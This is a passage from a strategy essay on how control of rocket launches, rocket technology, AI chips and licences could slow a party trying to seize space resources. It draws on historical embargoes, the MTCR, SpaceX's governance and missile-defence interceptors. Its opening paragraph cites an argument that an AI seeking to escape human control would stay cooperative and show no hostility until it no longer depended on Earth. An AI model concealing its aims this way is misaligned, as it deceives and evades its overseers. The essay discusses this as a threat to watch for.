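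A project that understood this dependence would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with its suppliers. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* argues that cooperating with Earth's economy would help an AI system that wants to escape human control grow for most of the build-up. The same would be true of a state or company. Outsiders might see no hostile behaviour until the imports no longer mattered, so they would need to watch how far the industry could supply itself rather than how its owner behaved. Falling imports per tonne of new machinery would be one of the clearest warnings.

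### Whether closure is decades away

Sceptics can point to a poor record. In 1981, Freitas and Zachary wanted a design that used only technology a dedicated programme could develop within two decades. In 2020, Borgue and Hein found that all existing self-replicating hardware only assembled ready-made parts, and concluded that full self-replication was infeasible with the AI and 3D printing of the time. No one has yet built a working machine on the Moon out of lunar soil.

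Turyshev thinks that, with sustained investment, pilot plants using local resources are credible within 10–20 years, but that renewing a broad range of industrial equipment would take further decades. The study is about human settlements, which also need food, air and medicine. A robotic industry could do without these, but it would have the same difficulty replacing bearings, sensors and chips.

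Sceptics have a stronger argument from supply chains on Earth. Davidson concedes in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world that no country could make semiconductors alone without a massive short-term loss of productivity. If the United States can't do it with its whole economy, a 100-tonne factory on the Moon seems to have no chance. The comparison is a little unfair, because countries import chips mainly to get good ones cheaply, whereas a space industry under embargo would accept worse chips that took more resources to make. It still suggests that the last 1% of self-sufficiency could take longer to reach than the first 99%.

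If the sceptics are right, controls would have decades to work but would be less necessary, because other countries would have time to build their own rockets and send their own seeds. Chokepoints matter most if closure takes perhaps five to fifteen years, which is long enough for an embargo to hurt but too short for rivals to catch up without one.

### Faster engineering on both sides

AI is the main reason to expect that space industry would depend on Earth for a shorter time. Borgue and Hein named immature AI as the most prominent constraint on their probe, and AI has improved far more since 2020 than 3D printers have. Metzger and colleagues' plan needed only robots that could learn from simple feedback, even by the end of the build-up, and they expected such robots by 2030. AI engineers could also make closure easier to reach by redesigning machines to use fewer elements and fewer kinds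 of part.

Growth could also outpace Davidson's estimate of one doubling a year. In their Forethought paper, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a robot that earns twice its cost in a year and so pays for itself within six months, which suggests a doubling time of months. Both estimates are for industry on Earth, which already has mines, roads and suppliers. A lunar factory would start without them, and better software can't speed up physical steps such as metal cooling in a mould.

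The same AI would help a party that has lost access to an input. At 99% closure, a fast-growing industry has eleven months before its stockpile runs out. If AI engineers could learn to make the missing parts in six months, the embargo would never cause a shortage. Rivals shut out of American rockets could likewise build their own sooner. Davidson thinks it unrealistic to stop other countries from obtaining and reverse-engineering chips or robots, although a machine built on the Moon and never sold would be harder to obtain.

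Suppose that industry in space doubles every year and a rival needs seven years to match the leader's rockets. By the time the rival can start, the leader's industry has doubled seven times and grown 128-fold. If AI triples the speed of both industrial growth and rocket development, the industry doubles every four months and the rival needs 28 months, which is still seven doublings. Only governments that still deliberate at the old speed are worse off. If they take nine months to agree on a cut-off, the industry grows 1.7-fold in that time without the AI speedup and almost fivefold with it.

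## What happened when launches and rocket technology were withheld

Governments have withheld launches and rocket technology several times since the 1970s, and these cases give some evidence of how long it takes to replace them. In the five best-known cases, the party that lost its supply eventually found or built another. This took between just under eight months and almost 22 years.

### Symphonie and Ariane

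France and Germany began work in 1967 on Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. They planned to launch them on Europa II, a European rocket, but it failed on its only flight and Europe cancelled it. *The utilization programme for the Symphonie satellite* describes how engineers then had to adapt the satellites to an American Delta rocket.

The US government wanted to protect Intelsat, the American-led organisation that ran the global network of communications satellites. A State Department document from the negotiations interpreted the terms to mean that anyone proposing a regional network had to persuade two-thirds of Intelsat's members that it would do no significant economic harm. In October 1972, the White House's *Launch Assurance Policy* offered to launch other countries' peaceful satellites, but only if they complied with "relevant international arrangements". NASA launched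 the two Symphonie satellites in 1974 and 1975 under a contract that ruled out commercial use, according to Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie*.

Ten European countries had already approved a new rocket, Ariane, in July 1973. ArianeGroup's *The genesis of Ariane 1* calls the American condition the impetus for the decision. ArianeGroup builds the rocket and may have an interest in emphasizing European independence, but Hubert Curien, a former head of the French space agency, also credited Symphonie with a part in Ariane's origins, according to Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications*. Ariane first flew in December 1979, a little over seven years after the White House announced its policy.

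Europe might have stayed dependent for longer if the United States had promised launches without conditions. Britain had argued since the 1960s that American rockets would be cheaper and better than European ones. In early 1971 US Secretary of State Rogers described a possible bargain to President Nixon (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*). In return for giving up their own launcher to join NASA's next big programme, the Europeans wanted an assurance that the United States would launch their regional communications satellites. The two sides never made that bargain, and by the early 1990s Europe's Ariane rockets had most of the world's commercial launch market.

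### India's hydrogen engine

In January 1991 the Indian space agency, ISRO, agreed to buy rocket engines and the know-how to make more from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos. The price was 235 crore (2.35 billion) rupees, according to the Indian magazine Frontline. The engines were *cryogenic*, meaning they burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and India wanted them to launch heavy communications satellites. Such engines are hard to build because hydrogen is liquid only below −253°C and the pumps turn about 40,000 times a minute (ISRO's *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage*).

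India had few alternative suppliers. Frontline reports that Japan apparently refused to share its engine, talks about an American one failed, and France asked for 1,000 crore rupees, more than four times the Soviet price.

The United States objected that the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries. In May 1992 it imposed two years of trade sanctions on both agencies. According to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026), an ISRO official had predicted that Moscow would be too weak to resist American pressure, but said nobody at ISRO would listen. Russia gave way in 1993. It sold India seven finished rocket stages and a mock-up, but not the technology to make them (Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal curbs hit cryogenic engine project*).

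ISRO had forecast in 1992 that it could develop such an engine in eight years. The government told the Parliament of India (2014) that the project started in 1994 and the engine first worked in flight on 5 January 2014. ISRO blames the refusal for the delay, but there were other causes. Police arrested Nambi Narayanan, a senior rocket engineer, in 1994 on spying charges that the courts later threw out, and the engine failed on its first flight in 2010.

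The seven Russian stages probably also made it less urgent for India to develop its own engine. According to The Space Review, India flew its new rocket with them from 2001 while it worked on that engine. The refusal therefore delayed the engine much more than it delayed India's launches.

### Satellites without American parts

In 1996 a Chinese rocket crashed with an American-built satellite on board. Congress responded by putting satellites under the State Department's arms-export rules, known as ITAR, from March 1999. Any satellite with American parts then needed a State Department licence and in practice could no longer fly on a Chinese rocket.

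The French company Alcatel Space decided in 2002 to build communications satellites without those parts, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier*. It launched one on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rules changed. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, built another "ITAR-free" satellite, Palapa-D, for an Indonesian customer that also wanted a Chinese launch. The rules were aimed at China, but they also drove away customers in friendly countries. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) quotes a manager at Com Dev, a Canadian supplier, as saying the company had reduced its American purchases because licences took too long.

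American companies' share of satellite manufacturing fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, according to *The Myth of ITAR-Free* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. TerraDaily reports a steeper fall in the commercial market, from a ten-year average of 75% to 45% in 2000. Ordinary competition probably explains some of the decline, since annual shares depend on a few large orders. But Alcatel's share doubled between 1998 and 2004, and The Space Review estimates that the export rules cost American manufacturers between $2.5 billion and $6 billion. William Reinsch, a former US export official, called it "market share that is permanently lost" in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011).

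The substitution was less complete than advertised. In 2013 the American electronics maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, and some of its controlled parts had gone into satellites sold as ITAR-free. Thales Alenia dropped its ITAR-free line. A company can wrongly believe that it no longer depends on a foreign supplier, and whoever holds the chokepoint might discover the dependence first.

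### A space station and 36 stranded satellites

The United States had long opposed letting China join the International Space Station. In April 2011 Congress confirmed the exclusion by barring NASA from working directly with China without special permission. But China had approved its own station seven months earlier, as part of a crewed programme that began in 1992. It launched the first module in April 2021 and finished assembling the station in late 2022.

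China launched the station's first module ten years after the ban, but that gap is weak evidence of what the ban achieved, because China would probably have built the station even without the ban. The 2017 failure of its Long March 5 rocket, which grounded the rocket for more than two years, probably delayed the station more than the ban did.

The dispute over Russia's refusal to launch satellites for OneWeb, a British internet company, ended much more quickly. In early March 2022, days after the invasion of Ukraine, 36 OneWeb satellites were on a Russian rocket at Baikonur, awaiting launch. Russia's space agency said it would launch them only if OneWeb guaranteed that no armed forces would use them and if the British government sold its stake in the company. Britain refused, and OneWeb suspended its launches from Baikonur.

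Within three weeks, OneWeb signed a contract with SpaceX, a direct competitor, and in April it signed another with ISRO's commercial arm. An Indian rocket carried the first 36 replacements in October 2022, and by March 2023 OneWeb had enough satellites in orbit for global coverage. It never recovered the stranded satellites and took a loss of $229 million.

India's LVM3 rocket has a hydrogen-burning upper stage that India developed itself after Russia refused in 1993 to teach it the technology. By 2022, India was selling LVM3 launches to OneWeb, whose satellites Russia had refused to launch.

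### The delays compared

The table counts from the refusal, or the announcement of the condition, to the first time the substitute worked.

| What was withheld, and by whom | Condition | Refusal | Work on substitute began | Substitute first worked | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Symphonie (United States) | No commercial use | October 1972 | 1973, after earlier European rockets | December 1979 | 7.2 years |
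| Hydrogen-engine technology (Russia, under US pressure) | Finished stages only | May 1992 | 1994 | January 2014 | 21.7 years |
| Satellites with American parts (United States) | No Chinese launch | March 1999 | 2002 | April 2005 | 6.1 years |
| Place on the International Space Station (United States) | No joint work without special permission | April 2011 | 2010 or earlier | April 2021 | 10.0 years |
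| Soyuz launches for OneWeb (Russia) | No military use, and Britain sells its stake | March 2022 | March 2022 | October 2022 | 0.6 years |

OneWeb's wait was short because two other suppliers already had suitable rockets. The other four delays involved building something new, but how advanced the technology was doesn't explain why some lasted longer than others. An American hydrogen engine first flew in 1963, yet India, which had a small budget and could use Russian stages in the meantime, needed two decades to develop one in the 1990s and 2000s.

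Building up a full supply of launches can also take years after the first success. Ariane made its first commercial flight in 1984, more than four years after its first launch. A project that needed hundreds of flights a year would have to wait considerably longer than the table suggests.

Every target in the table eventually got what it wanted, but a delay of six or seven years would still be very useful to a coalition trying to prevent a seizure. In that time, other countries might develop large reusable rockets and space industries of their own. Even the shorter delays for new hardware are long compared with the months by which chip controls seem to have held back Chinese AI. The Symphonie condition also achieved its immediate purpose, because the two satellites never carried commercial traffic.

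Withholding launches or technology often led to a new competitor. Ariane took business from American rockets, Alcatel took it from American satellite makers, and India now sells launches. Each new supplier makes the next refusal less effective, so a holder that uses its chokepoint in a trade dispute may no longer have it when someone tries to seize the asteroids.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

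The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which the United States invoked against India, is the closest thing to an agreement on withholding rockets. Seven Western countries announced it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016, but China is not a member.

The main threshold is the ability to carry 500 kg for 300 km. According to a history quoted in CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, the weight came from a US weapons laboratory's estimate that new nuclear states' lightest weapons would weigh 450–1,000 kg. The distance was based on the Korean peninsula, the smallest region where planners expected such missiles to spread. Nearly any rocket that can put a useful satellite in orbit exceeds the threshold.

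Members divide exports into two categories:

- Category I covers complete rockets above the threshold and their major parts, such as stages and engines. Members start from a "strong presumption" that they will refuse to export these, and they never export factories for making them.
- Category II covers smaller rockets with a range of at least 300 km, as well as materials, propellants and components that often have other uses. Members decide case by case.

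According to the MTCR guidelines, the regime is "not designed to impede national space programs" that could not contribute to weapons of mass destruction. This exception is narrow because launchers and ballistic missiles use almost the same technology. Hydrogen engines are poorly suited to missiles because they can't be kept fuelled and ready for long, but the United States still opposed India's purchase of them.

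The MTCR is not a treaty and has no penalties. No member can veto another's sale, though CSIS reports that members have agreed not to sell what another member has refused to sell. American law adds some force by allowing Washington to impose sanctions on foreign sellers, typically a two-year ban on US government contracts, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance*.

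### Whether it slowed anyone down

Karp writes in *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* that about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, but only four were candidates by 2012. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, similarly thinks the spread of missiles that could deliver weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". But the Cold War ended soon after the missile control regime began, and Karp accepts that its end and the decline of wars between states played major roles.

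*Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (Barkley, 2008) used data on 119 countries from 1967 to 1997 and found that norms arising from the MTCR made countries less likely to acquire ballistic missiles, but not by enough to offset the incentive to acquire them when neighbouring countries had them. Mistry's *Beyond the MTCR* concludes that the regime may weaken a government's determination for a time but cannot prevent it from eventually building missiles.

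North Korea shows how much one holdout matters. It began exporting ballistic missiles in 1987, the year the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) started. Russia and China agreed to restrain their own exports, but North Korea never accepted any limit. Pollack (2011) therefore judges the diplomacy to restrain missile exports only "partly effective".

In the Arms Control Association's *Looking Back*, Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu argues that the regime may even have helped some programmes win support at home. India officially justified its missile programme partly as protection against embargoes. It is hard to know how much weight to give this justification, because a government that wanted missiles for other reasons would also have a strong incentive to blame other countries for its decision to build them.

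### The programmes that stopped

The five cases in the table are well known partly because they produced a new rocket, engine or station. Programmes that ended partly because of a refusal are easier to forget, and leaving them out makes substitution look faster and more certain than it was.

Argentina worked with Egypt and Iraq on Condor II, a missile with a planned range of about 1,000 km. Argentina cancelled it in the early 1990s and joined the MTCR in 1993. South Africa developed a satellite launcher with Israeli help and tested its stages, but gave it up before putting a satellite in orbit. South Africa joined the MTCR in 1995.

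Brazil kept its space launcher programme going for longer. It joined the MTCR in 1995 in return for American technical help with the launcher, according to Karp. The launcher failed twice in flight, and in 2003 a third caught fire on the pad, killing 21 people. Brazil cancelled the programme in 2016 without reaching orbit.

If we add these three programmes to the five in the table and count them as delays that never ended, the median delay rises from 7.2 years to between 10 and 22. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and this calculation overstates the effect of the refusals. Sidhu says the embargo was only a contributing factor, and that Argentina, Brazil and South Africa changed course at least as much because of domestic politics and calmer relations with their neighbours.

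A country or company trying to seize the solar system's resources would probably resemble China more than Argentina. It would have plenty of money and would not give up if it lost the help of foreign engineers. The abandoned programmes are better evidence about less committed participants, such as a partner whose government could be persuaded not to supply parts for a seizure. Deals like Brazil's, which offered help with a permitted project, might also work on these participants.

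### Looser American rules

The United States used to apply the MTCR more strictly than the text required. From 1993 its policy was not to encourage new launcher programmes even in member countries, and not to support non-members' programmes at all. Van Diepen's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* describes how a January 2025 memorandum relaxed this. Officials may now support launcher programmes in "certain partners with strong export control systems", apparently including some outside the regime, and consider others case by case. In September 2025 the Trump administration also began to treat some large drones like fighter aircraft rather than missiles.

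The White House went further in its space transportation policy of August 2026, which gave the State and Commerce Departments 120 days, until 18 December, to update their export controls so that American companies can sell more launch technology to allies. CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026) welcomes the change but says the detailed regulations have mostly not been updated to match such policies. The policy doesn't specify which allies will benefit, and Boucher (2026), in *U.S. space transportation policy leaves Canada's export status open*, points out that even Canada will have to wait for the new rules to learn whether it is included.

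Van Diepen, a former US nonproliferation official, warns that these changes will make it harder to stop other governments from selling missile technology under the label of space launch. The changes would also increase the number of countries with rockets, making the world less dependent on American launches. But any coalition that wanted to stop a seizure by cutting off launches would then need to persuade more suppliers.

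### What AI engineers would change

People did all the engineering in these cases, and AI could do much of it faster. It might have found the fault in India's engine in days, but India would still have had to build and test new parts. Nearly four years passed between the engine's failure and its first success. Rocketry was getting easier even without advanced AI, as better electronics and manufacturing spread. Alberque and Wright (2021), in *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*, count 23 countries with cruise missiles, up from three in 1987.

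Suppose a seven-year delay consists of four years of design, two of building and testing, and one in which politicians decide whether to pay for it. If AI makes the design work ten times faster and the building and testing one and a half times faster, but has no effect on the politicians, the delay becomes

4/10 + 2/1.5 + 1 ≈ 2.7 years

The shorter wait looks much worse for whoever is withholding the technology, unless AI also triples the growth rate of a competitor's industry in space, as in the earlier example. That industry would then double about eight times in 2.7 years, rather than seven times in seven years, so the shorter wait would help the target little.

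AI could also lengthen delays. A holder might withhold AI chips along with the rockets, so that the target could run fewer AI engineers to develop a substitute. Export officials could use AI to trace front companies and falsely labeled parts like those the Texas chip smuggler used. A country cut off from AI-designed rockets might also have to match a design that was improving every month, whereas India was trying to match an engine that other countries had flown for decades.

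None of this would have made much difference to OneWeb, which needed a contract and a launch slot rather than new technology. A target that can buy from another supplier doesn't need better engineers, human or AI.

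## When the holder of the chokepoint is the one to be restrained

OneWeb found new launches within weeks because SpaceX and ISRO were willing to sell them. A party that owned its rockets would not need a willing seller, and only its own government could stop it from launching. This is a problem for the fourth premise, that parties willing to prevent a seizure are able to withhold the inputs. In heavy launch, one American company carries most of the world's payload under licences from the US government, and that company and the US government are the parties best placed to attempt a seizure.

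### Who controls SpaceX

SpaceX sold shares to the public for the first time in June 2026 and raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026). Its founder and chief executive, Elon Musk, kept control. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Musk owns over 90% of the Class B shares, which carry ten. Musk had 84.3% of the votes before the sale and 83.5% after it, according to SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), and the new shareholders got about 1%.

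Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. Fund overseers pointed out in a letter that he can therefore be fired only if he votes against himself (Fortune, 2026). Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the provision "not common" in Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*, since boards usually keep the power to dismiss a chief executive. The Council of Institutional Investors (2026) complained to SpaceX that the public shareholders would have "little or no voice". Directors or investors who feared the political consequences of a bid for the asteroids could stop it at most large companies, but at SpaceX they could do little more than resign, sue or sell their shares.

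SpaceX also owns more of what a seizure would need than it used to. In February 2026 it acquired xAI, which had already merged with the social network X. Musk also has a financial incentive to pursue large projects in space. He could receive up to a billion shares if he meets goals that include a Mars settlement of at least a million people, according to Bloomberg Tax's *SpaceX Filing Reveals $4.28 Billion Loss, Musk’s Tight Grip* (2026). Supporting a settlement of that size would take much of the same industry as a seizure, though the settlement would not itself be one.

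### What the US government can do to a launch company

The government's strongest power is the launch licence. American law lets the Transportation Secretary suspend a licence, or halt a launch immediately, to protect public safety, national security or foreign policy. The FAA regularly uses a milder form of this power. SpaceX reported in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that after several Starship test flights, including the twelfth, the FAA grounded the rocket until it was satisfied about public safety. At the time of that filing, a ship could not return to its launch site without an FAA waiver, so the agency could have prevented full reuse by refusing one.

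| Power | What it affects | How fast it works | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch licence | Every launch, including launches from abroad | Hours | Does nothing about machines already in space |
| Radio licences | Satellites' links with the ground | Months, or at once in a war or emergency | Laser links need no radio licence |
| Export controls | Foreign customers, partners and suppliers | Days to months | Launching something into space is not an export |
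| Government contracts | About a fifth of SpaceX's revenue in 2025 | Weeks | The government needs the services |
| Defense Production Act | The order in which a company serves its customers | Days to weeks | Redirects rockets rather than grounding them |

Cancelling contracts would hurt SpaceX less than it once would have. A fifth of its 2025 revenue is about $3.7 billion. The AI company Anthropic has a contract to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute, or four times that amount over a year, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). But SpaceX invested $16.7 billion in the first three months of 2026, and at that rate the money from its share sale would last about 15 months. Financial pressure could therefore slow a project as large as the million-satellite Starmind. It would hardly affect a seed, since the 11 Starship flights for NASA's design would cost only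 about $150 million if each ship and booster flew ten times.

SpaceX warns investors that it may launch its own payloads ahead of government ones to reach its goals for orbital computing. The president could use the Defense Production Act to require that national defence orders come first. Taking over the company would be harder, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952, during the Korean War, that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress.

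A company acting against its own government would have to hide a seed among its ordinary flights. Even if it succeeded, its managers, ground controllers and bank accounts would still be in the United States, so officials could order the staff to shut the machines down. The company would need to keep the seed secret until the machines could run without operators or supplies. A company acting alone is therefore less likely to seize space resources than one with its government's support.

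### The duty to supervise

Governments are responsible for what their companies do in space. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities by the appropriate state. The United States therefore cannot excuse an unlawful appropriation on the grounds that a private firm did it. Article IX lets other countries ask for consultations if they think a planned activity could interfere harmfully with their own.

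Neither article gives other countries a way to make the United States act, because the treaty has no court or inspectorate. Within the United States, no agency has clear authority to supervise mining or manufacturing in space. In an August 2025 order on commercial space, the White House told the Commerce Department to propose a way of authorising such activities. A government that favoured a project could approve it quickly, watch it loosely and still claim to have met its duty.

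### The quarrel over Dragon

On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel with Musk, President Trump wrote that the easiest way to save money in the budget would be to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would immediately begin decommissioning Dragon, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station, but he withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported the following month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that NASA and the Pentagon could not do without most of them.

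Carrying out either threat would have hurt the side that made it. NASA's only other way to carry crews was Russia's Soyuz, because no other American spacecraft was ready. Boeing's Starliner had returned without its astronauts in 2024 after thruster problems. SpaceX would have lost billions of dollars and given the government a reason to use its other powers.

The main threats lasted less than a day and had nothing to do with space resources, so the episode is weak evidence about a seizure. It does suggest that a government may hesitate to use powers it clearly has. Grounding SpaceX's rockets would also have grounded NASA's crews and much of the Pentagon's satellite programme.

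The government has since come to rely on SpaceX even more. In May 2026 the company won two major Pentagon contracts that could change how the armed forces find targets and communicate in battle, according to Space Foundation's *SpaceX IPO closes higher than $160 per share* (2026). United Launch Alliance, another American launch company, returned its Vulcan rocket to flight that month after several delays.

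Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) compare such firms to the East India Company, the trading company that came to rule much of India. One of them, Dr Terzi, says that governments now "depend on companies they cannot command". This slightly overstates the problem, since Washington can command SpaceX if it accepts the consequences. The school's proposals would make those consequences less severe. They call for the United States to keep other launch companies in business and to write conditions on competition and data access into its contracts while it is still an important customer.

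The history of the East India Company shows that a government can be slow to restrain a powerful company. The British Parliament first regulated the company's government in 1773, eight years after the company gained the right to tax Bengal, and did not replace its rule until 1858. A space industry that doubled every year would grow 256-fold in eight years.

### When the government is a partner

The US government and SpaceX may not quarrel. Both want many more launches, and the Pentagon wants the satellites that SpaceX builds. Brookings' *How much influence do private firms have over space policy* notes that private-sector leaders have gained influence in the Trump administration, including the top job at NASA. If the two pursued space resources together, the people entitled to use the powers in the table would not want to use them.

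Congress, the courts and voters could still object. A project that depended on Earth for five to fifteen years would have to survive at least one presidential election, and perhaps four. But a new president who disliked the project would inherit its lead and might find that hard to give up. Foreign governments would have even less say. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that a few companies' control of space infrastructure already excludes most states from important decisions about communications and security.

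### Pulling up the ladder

A government that led in space could also try to stop others from following. In January 2025 Trump ordered a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would include *space-based interceptors*, satellites that ram missiles while their engines are still burning. Interceptors that can hit missiles on the way up can probably also hit rockets carrying cargo, so the United States might use them to "pull up the ladder" by blocking other countries' launches. Forethought's *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance* (Parrack and Davidson, 2026) discusses this possibility.

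Interceptors in low orbit are always moving, so most of them are in the wrong place at any given moment. Stein, Lewis and Lair, in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, use this fact to estimate how many a defender needs. In a simplified version of their model, an interceptor with speed *v* can reach targets within a distance *v*(*b* − *t*), where *b* is how long the target's engines burn and *t* is how long the defender takes to detect it and release the interceptor. If *R* is the Earth's radius, the number of satellites needed to keep one within reach is

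*N* = 4*R*² / (*v*²(*b* − *t*)²)

The full model also allows for latitude and the size of the missiles' launch area. The table uses a release time of 45 seconds and an interceptor speed of 4 km/s, which Stein and colleagues think is the most feasible. The last row uses a typical burn time for the rocket.

| Target | Burn time | Reach of one interceptor | Satellites needed to keep one in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
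| Topol, a Russian solid-fuel missile | 186 s | 560 km | 510 |
| Hwasong-15, a North Korean liquid-fuel missile | 289 s | 980 km | 170 |
| Rocket going to orbit | About 500 s | 1,800 km | 50 |

Stopping a space launch is therefore much easier than stopping a missile attack. An attacker may fire dozens of missiles at once, and Stein and colleagues find that a useful defence needs several thousand to tens of thousands of interceptors. Space rockets usually launch one at a time, from pads that everyone can see, and about 100 satellites would keep two interceptors within reach of each launch. At two tonnes apiece, all 100 would fit on a dozen Falcon 9 flights, which would cost about $900 million. About 250 satellites would keep one interceptor within reach even if the commander took five minutes to decide.

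A country whose interceptors missed the rocket could try again once the cargo was in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) points out that weapons built to destroy missiles can also destroy satellites. Attacking cargo in orbit would be a blockade rather than a chokepoint, but a country that built Golden Dome for defence could impose such a blockade whether or not it had planned to.

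Some American strategists would welcome the overlap. A workshop at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory recommended "multi-role defenders" that could protect American territory and satellites, and advised against building separate systems for attack and defence (Center for Global Security Research, 2025). The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in defence companies, argues that in a space war a country should try to stop its enemies from launching, though it admits this is controversial.

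### How rivals could resist

The Forethought podcast discusses several ways for rivals to fight back, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A force of 100 interceptors has only about two near any one launch pad, so a rival that disabled those two could get a rocket up before others arrived. Strikes on launch sites would work more slowly, by preventing the holder from replacing interceptors. Interceptors last about five years in their low orbits, so without replacements the force would lose about a fifth of its original number every year.

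Stein and colleagues conclude that highly effective countermeasures are within easy reach of Russia and China. Their conclusion is about missiles. A space programme would have a harder task, because a warhead has to survive for only half an hour, whereas a cargo ship might wait in low orbit for weeks while tankers refuel it. But the blockade would have to work for years, and each successful launch could deliver part of a seed.

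American satellites are targets too. SpaceX says some foreign governments have publicly discussed using anti-satellite weapons against Starlink. Interceptors that threatened a rival's nuclear missiles would also give that rival a reason to attack the interceptors before there were enough of them to be effective.

Debris would be a poor substitute for interceptors. In an analysis for Forethought, Moorhouse estimates today's risk at about one fatal collision per two million launches through low orbit. Under pessimistic assumptions, about 78% of launches would still get through after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, so a determined rival could compensate by launching 28% more rockets. Debris spread on purpose could stop more launches, but the United States has more satellites to lose than anyone else.

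Parrack expects that the United States would hold back from locking others out, which seems plausible. Shooting down a peaceful Chinese launch would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a country with most of the world's heavy rockets could get ahead without firing at anyone. But other governments could not rely on this restraint, because the next president could reverse it in a day, using the same satellites. Restraint also would not prevent the United States from seizing space resources by outbuilding everyone else.

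### Dolman and Deudney

Everett Dolman, who taught strategy to US Air Force officers, argued in *Astropolitik* (2002) that the United States should take control of access to space. It would leave the Outer Space Treaty, which any party can do with a year's notice, and support national ownership of territory in space. It would then use weapons in low Earth orbit to police launches. Other countries could still send up peaceful cargo if they announced it in advance, but the United States would shoot down unannounced launches. Dolman thought a single democratic power in charge would be safer than several rivals arming themselves in orbit, and would encourage more countries and companies to do business there.

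Dolman's plan might well prevent a seizure by China or a private company. It has no safeguard against a seizure by the United States, which Dolman trusts to use its power kindly because it is a democracy. Rivals would also have to accept the plan while they could still resist it, and Dolman wrote before China had launched its first astronaut.

Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, takes nearly the opposite view in *Dark Skies* (2020). He argues that large-scale expansion into space would make catastrophe more likely. Whoever commanded the orbits around Earth could dominate everyone below, people who learned to divert asteroids could also aim them at cities, and distant colonies might become enemies. Deudney would keep scientific missions and the satellites that serve people on Earth, strengthen arms control, and give up on colonies for the foreseeable future.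 Part of his case rests on counting ballistic missiles as a space technology. That makes the record of space expansion look worse, but governments would have wanted missiles even if nobody had wanted to settle space.

If every capable country followed Deudney's advice, nobody would seize the solar system, but a single country that ignored it would have no competition. His programme therefore needs a way to stop a country that breaks the rules, and the most obvious one is control over launches. Dolman would give that control to the United States, but Deudney considers such concentrated power one of the main dangers.

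### What everyone else holds

The best lever outside the United States and China is still the supply of AI chips and the machines that make them. SpaceX says it buys all its graphics chips through individual purchase orders and has no long-term contracts with its direct suppliers. Its plans for AI in orbit need far more chips than it can currently get. It intends to build a chip factory called Terafab. It has worked with Tesla and Intel on the project, but neither has to stay involved. Even if Terafab succeeds, it would need machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips, so SpaceX would become less dependent on Taiwan but not on the Netherlands.

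Foreign customers also matter to SpaceX. Its internet business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion in 2025, while its rocket and AI businesses together lost $7 billion. Starlink needs permission from each country where it operates, which its government can withdraw. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's assets there because of alleged offences by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. X gave in within weeks, and Brazil let it back online that October. Pressure on one of Musk's companies can evidently influence another, though obeying a court order about a social network is a much smaller concession than giving up the asteroids.

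Ground stations give a few countries some influence over missions beyond Earth orbit. NASA talks to its distant spacecraft through large antennas in California, Spain and Australia, spaced so that every part of the sky is always in view of at least one. If Spain and Australia refused to help, an American operator would lose contact with its lunar machines for part of each day until it built other stations or relay satellites. That would delay a seed that needed constant supervision, but probably by months rather than years.

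Governments also file claims to radio frequencies through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and earlier claims generally have priority. SpaceX, which is acquiring some old and valuable rights from the American company EchoStar, warns that several countries may ignore this priority and favour their own operators. A country can enforce such a decision on its own territory, but it cannot shut off a transmitter in Texas or on the Moon.

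Other countries' rockets are useful mainly for competing with the holder of the chokepoint. According to a16z, 14 organisations successfully launched more than one orbital rocket in 2025: four American, six Chinese and four from elsewhere. Several of these organisations' governments could eventually send a seed of their own.

| Party | Strongest lever | Whom it can restrain | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
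| US government | Launch licences | SpaceX and other American firms | May be a partner, and needs the launches |
| SpaceX | Heavy launch | US space programmes, and countries without large rockets | Its staff, money and licences are under American control |
| Congress and US courts | Laws, budgets and rulings | The US government and SpaceX | Slow |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | Chip supply | Almost anyone who needs new AI chips | Retaliation, and chips already sold |
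| China | Rare earths | American and allied manufacturers | Buyers can stockpile what a seed needs |
| Countries that use Starlink | Permission to operate | SpaceX, through its income | A seed costs little |

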